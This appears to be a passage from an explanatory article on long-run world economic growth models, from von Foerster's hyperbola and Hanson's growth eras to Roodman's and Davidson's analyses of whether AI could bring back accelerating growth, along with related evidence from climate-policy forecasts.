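Population was still slightly ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted date, as Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* It fell behind soon afterwards and was about 8.3 billion when the day came. The growth rate fell behind about twenty years before population size did. The formula sets it at 0.99 divided by the number of years left, and actual growth dropped below that in the mid-1970s.

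In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation for the hyperbola. In a poor farming society, extra output supports more people instead of making each person richer, so population rises with technology. A larger population also has more ideas, so technology improves faster. If technology's growth rate is proportional to population, population follows von Foerster's equation. Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) reports that the fit up to 1960 was slightly steeper than von Foerster's, with an exponent of 2.22.

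The feedback broke because people stopped having more children as they got richer. According to Roodman, world fertility fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Output kept rising, so a shortage of food or space did not cause the forecast to fail, and its failure is poor evidence of a ceiling on output.

### Eras of steady growth

Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes the same history without a hyperbola. Each era has its own constant growth rate, and a new era begins when a much faster kind of growth becomes large enough to dominate the economy. Hanson fitted this pattern to 54 estimates of world output covering two million years. The preferred version has three eras:

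| Era | Doubling time | Began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

In Hanson's version, the industrial doubling time is shorter than the roughly 15 years observed in 2000 because the change from farming to industry was still under way then. The average error is 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. But Hanson's version has eight adjustable parameters and a hyperbola has three, so some of the improvement comes from the extra parameters.

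If the next change speeds up growth as much as earlier ones did, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In a revision that December, Hanson suggested a doubling time measured in days. The timing of the next change is much less certain, and different ways of comparing the eras give dates from 1976, which had already passed, to 2120. Hanson also thought such growth would reach physical limits within a few decades at most, so a constant growth rate within an era does not imply constant growth for centuries.

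Hanson tested the method by forecasting the twentieth century from data up to 1900 only. A simpler version with four added exponentials forecast 35-fold growth and the preferred version forecast 22-fold, compared with the actual 37-fold. The preferred version has been less accurate since 2000, and its forecasts have been too high. It implies growth of about 5.7% a year in 2020, when farming and industry were supposed to contribute equally. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, or about 3.7% a year.

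### A hyperbola with random shocks

Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, returned to accelerating growth but added chance. In simplified form, world output Y grows at the rate

sY^B + δ + random shocks

The first term represents feedback, in which a larger economy can invest more in technology, people and machines. The constant δ covers steady influences such as depreciation, and the shocks represent events such as epidemics. If B is above zero, growth can accelerate to infinity. A shock changes all later growth, so an early epidemic might delay an invention by a thousand years. Actual history is one of many paths the equation could have produced.

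Roodman's preferred data start in 10,000 BC. World output is population multiplied by income per person, but income estimates reach back only to the year 1. Roodman assumes a subsistence income of $400 a year for 10,000 BC. He fills most of the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose with population.

The estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. Starting from output in 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047. Adding older data, or yearly figures after 1950, moves the median to between 2041 and 2060. The calculated probability that output never becomes infinite is about 10^−69, but this figure is valid only if the equation holds at every level of output.

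A simple calculation shows why 2047 looks too early. Without shocks or depreciation, the time left before output becomes infinite is 1/(Bg), where g is the present growth rate. For that time to have been 28 years in 2019, the economy would already have had to be growing by 6.5% a year. At the actual rate of 3.7%, it is about 50 years, and it remains so for as long as the growth rate stays constant. Roodman's own checks also suggest that 2047 is too early, since each observation since 1960 has been lower in the predicted range than the one before.

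Roodman treats the infinity as a sign that the equation leaves something out, and suggests three possible omissions. Real economies invest in steps, which would make output enormous but finite. People would change how much they invest as conditions changed. Natural resources are limited, and in one simulation where growth uses up a stock of them, output accelerates and then collapses to zero. Roodman therefore takes the result as evidence that the world economy is less stable than standard growth theory suggests, and does not treat 2047 as a literal forecast.

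### Whether AI could restore the feedback

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) examines whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year before 2100. Growth first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BC, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. If that pattern continued, growth would reach 30% within a few decades. But output per person in the leading economies has grown steadily by about 2% a year for 150 years, and extending that trend implies no acceleration.

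In Davidson's explanation, growth accelerated because of a feedback loop between ideas, output and population, and it stopped accelerating soon after that loop broke in about 1880. If AI systems could do the work of researchers and other workers, extra output could pay for more AI systems, and the loop would resume.

Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. Stagnation is also plausible, because the number of human researchers will probably grow more slowly while ideas get harder to find. This reasoning makes better use of the historical record than extending a hyperbolic curve does, because it identifies what would have to change for growth to explode. But the record contains no example of a machine replacing people throughout the feedback loop that drives growth, so we can't use it to estimate how likely that change is.

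### Three curves from the same starting point

Some economists doubt that past growth was even steadily exponential. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that productivity rises by about the same amount each year, not by the same percentage, and that the yearly amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Hanson also divides history into eras, but growth within each of his eras is exponential rather than linear. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reports strong evidence for linear growth across countries and periods, and finds that professional forecasts are linear too.

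The table shows world output under three growth curves, as a multiple of its present level. All three start at 3% growth a year, and the last uses Roodman's value of B without shocks or depreciation.

| Years from now | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.75 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 24 |
| 80 | 3.4 | 11 | infinite after 61 years |
| 280 | 9.4 | 4,400 | – |

After 25 years, the highest forecast is only one and a half times the lowest. After 280 years, the exponential forecast is more than 400 times the linear one, and the hyperbolic forecast reached infinity two centuries earlier. For forecasts over centuries, the choice of curve matters far more than a more precise estimate of present growth.

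### Looking for signs of acceleration

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) looked in US data for early signs of explosive growth. He counts growth above 20% a year as a singularity, so growth need not become infinite to qualify. In his model, computers and software improve quickly while the supply of labour grows slowly. If this information capital can easily replace labour, with an elasticity of substitution above 1, growth keeps rising and almost all income eventually goes to capital. In one simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, growth exceeds the chart's range after about 70 years. If the elasticity is below 1, the slow growth of labour limits economic growth.

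Nordhaus derived six tests from the model. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates some of them monthly in *Tracking the economic singularity*:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's assessment, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Not tracked |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | Positive | Strong evidence |
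| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Negative | Not tracked |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Positive | Mild to strong evidence |
| Official figures miss rapid productivity growth | Negative | Not tracked |

Only two of Nordhaus's tests were positive, and extending those trends put the singularity about a century or more away. That estimate is flawed because Nordhaus extended capital's share of income in a straight line, which excludes the acceleration the test is supposed to detect. The results are good evidence that no explosion had begun, but weak evidence about how soon one could begin.

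The Stanford Digital Economy Lab follows 12 indicators, including interest rates and electricity generation. In July 2026 it rated two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and saw no decisive evidence overall. Both strong ratings are for shares that were already rising before the recent advances in AI. The lab compares new figures with the level in 2010 rather than with the earlier trend, so a trend that simply continues can earn a strong rating. Growth in output and productivity, the most direct signs, remained neutral.

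Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the lab, is more optimistic about recent figures. He estimated that US productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade, but said it would take several more periods of growth to confirm a trend (Fortune, 2026). CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* compares the rise with 2009, when labour input fell faster than output. In the boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth accelerated to about 5% a year.

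One year of fast growth would not show how the economy will grow in the long run. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) fits a simple statistical model to US growth since late 2020. A quarter of growth at an annual rate of 10% would be far outside the model's 99% range, but a quarter at 5% would not. In 2001, according to the same article, Ray Kurzweil expected growth to exceed 3.5% a year. Between 2002 and 2024 it did so only in 2004 and in 2021, when the economy was recovering from the pandemic.

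### Growth in climate policy

Governments need forecasts over centuries to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage in today's money from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Economic growth affects both future emissions and people's ability to adapt. Davidson found that most of the growth projections to 2100 he examined, including those used in climate forecasts, treat technology as an outside input that usually improves at a constant percentage rate. This builds in steady growth as an assumption and leaves no way for AI to speed up research.

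*Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) combines a survey of experts with a statistical forecast. Its median forecast is that world output per person will grow 2.1% a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. At 2.1% a year, output per person in 2100 would be 6.5 times its 2010 level. It would be 2.4 times that level if growth were one standard deviation lower, and 17 times if growth were one standard deviation higher. Christensen and colleagues emphasise that this range is much wider than climate studies had assumed.

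The survey was not designed to measure the chance of explosive growth from AI. According to Davidson, the experts saw growth figures for 1900 to 2000 but were told nothing about growth's longer-run acceleration or about advanced AI. They were not asked about outcomes they considered less than 10% likely. All of them gave a 90% chance that average growth would be below 5% a year.

A 90-year average can also stay low even if growth becomes explosive near the end. If income per person grew by 2.1% a year for 80 years and then by 30% a year for ten, the average would be 4.9%, just within the 5% limit. The survey is therefore strong evidence that these experts did not expect explosive growth to start early in the century, but weaker evidence about what they expected for its last decade.

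In *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, Müller, Stock and Watson (2019) forecast income per person over the next 100 years using data from 113 countries between 1900 and 2017. Their model combines a worldwide growth trend, whose rate can shift for long periods, with each country's slow movements around that trend. In the data, average income in the rich countries of the OECD rose ninefold, or about 1.9% a year, and the median country grew by 2.1% a year.

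Müller and colleagues stress that the resulting forecasts have a very wide range, but the range comes from the variation seen since 1900. Growth can drift up or down in this model, but a larger economy does not make growth accelerate, so the model has no mechanism for an AI-driven growth explosion. A sample that starts in 1900 also leaves out the beginning of the industrial revolution.

Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, combined this model with the judgement of growth experts to produce scenarios up to 2300. The scenarios therefore include transformative AI only to the extent that the experts allowed for it. Even ordinary differences in growth add up over such a long period. Between 2020 and 2300, growth of 1% a year would make people 16 times richer, and growth of 2% would make them 256 times richer. An economy that doubled every two weeks, which Hanson considered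 possible, would grow 256-fold in 16 weeks.

### What the record can show about a ceiling

Roodman estimates that world output grew about 46,000-fold between 10,000 BC and 2019, which is fewer than 16 doublings in about 12,000 years. If the economy were to reach a ceiling after another 16 doublings, past growth would contain almost no sign of it.

If growth follows the logistic equation, a ceiling on output lowers the growth rate by a fraction equal to current output divided by the ceiling. An economy that would otherwise grow by 3% a year would grow by 2.997% if the ceiling were a thousand times present output, a difference too small for any national statistics to detect. If the ceiling were only ten times present output, the economy would still grow by 2.7%, and an ageing population or a few bad years could easily account for the difference.

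The slowdown since the 1960s could therefore be an early sign of a ceiling, the result of falling fertility, or a temporary pause in a longer acceleration. The direct evidence is strongest for falling fertility, but it does not rule out the other two. Jones and Tonetti's simulations suggest that more decades of data may not help much in telling them apart.

The historical record is more informative about changes in the growth rate. The rate has risen about a hundredfold in seven thousand years, so growth does not have to stay as steady as it has been for the past 150 years. But the evidence is a single history with very few major changes of pace, and its oldest figures are rough. Roodman uses an uncertainty of 100% for population in 10,000 BC and 75% for the year 1.

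A selection effect may also make acceleration look more natural than it was. When Roodman fitted the equation to data from a million years ago onwards, the fit implied a 98% chance that the economy of that time would never take off. Economists would exist only in a world where it did, so finding acceleration in the historical record does not show that it was likely.
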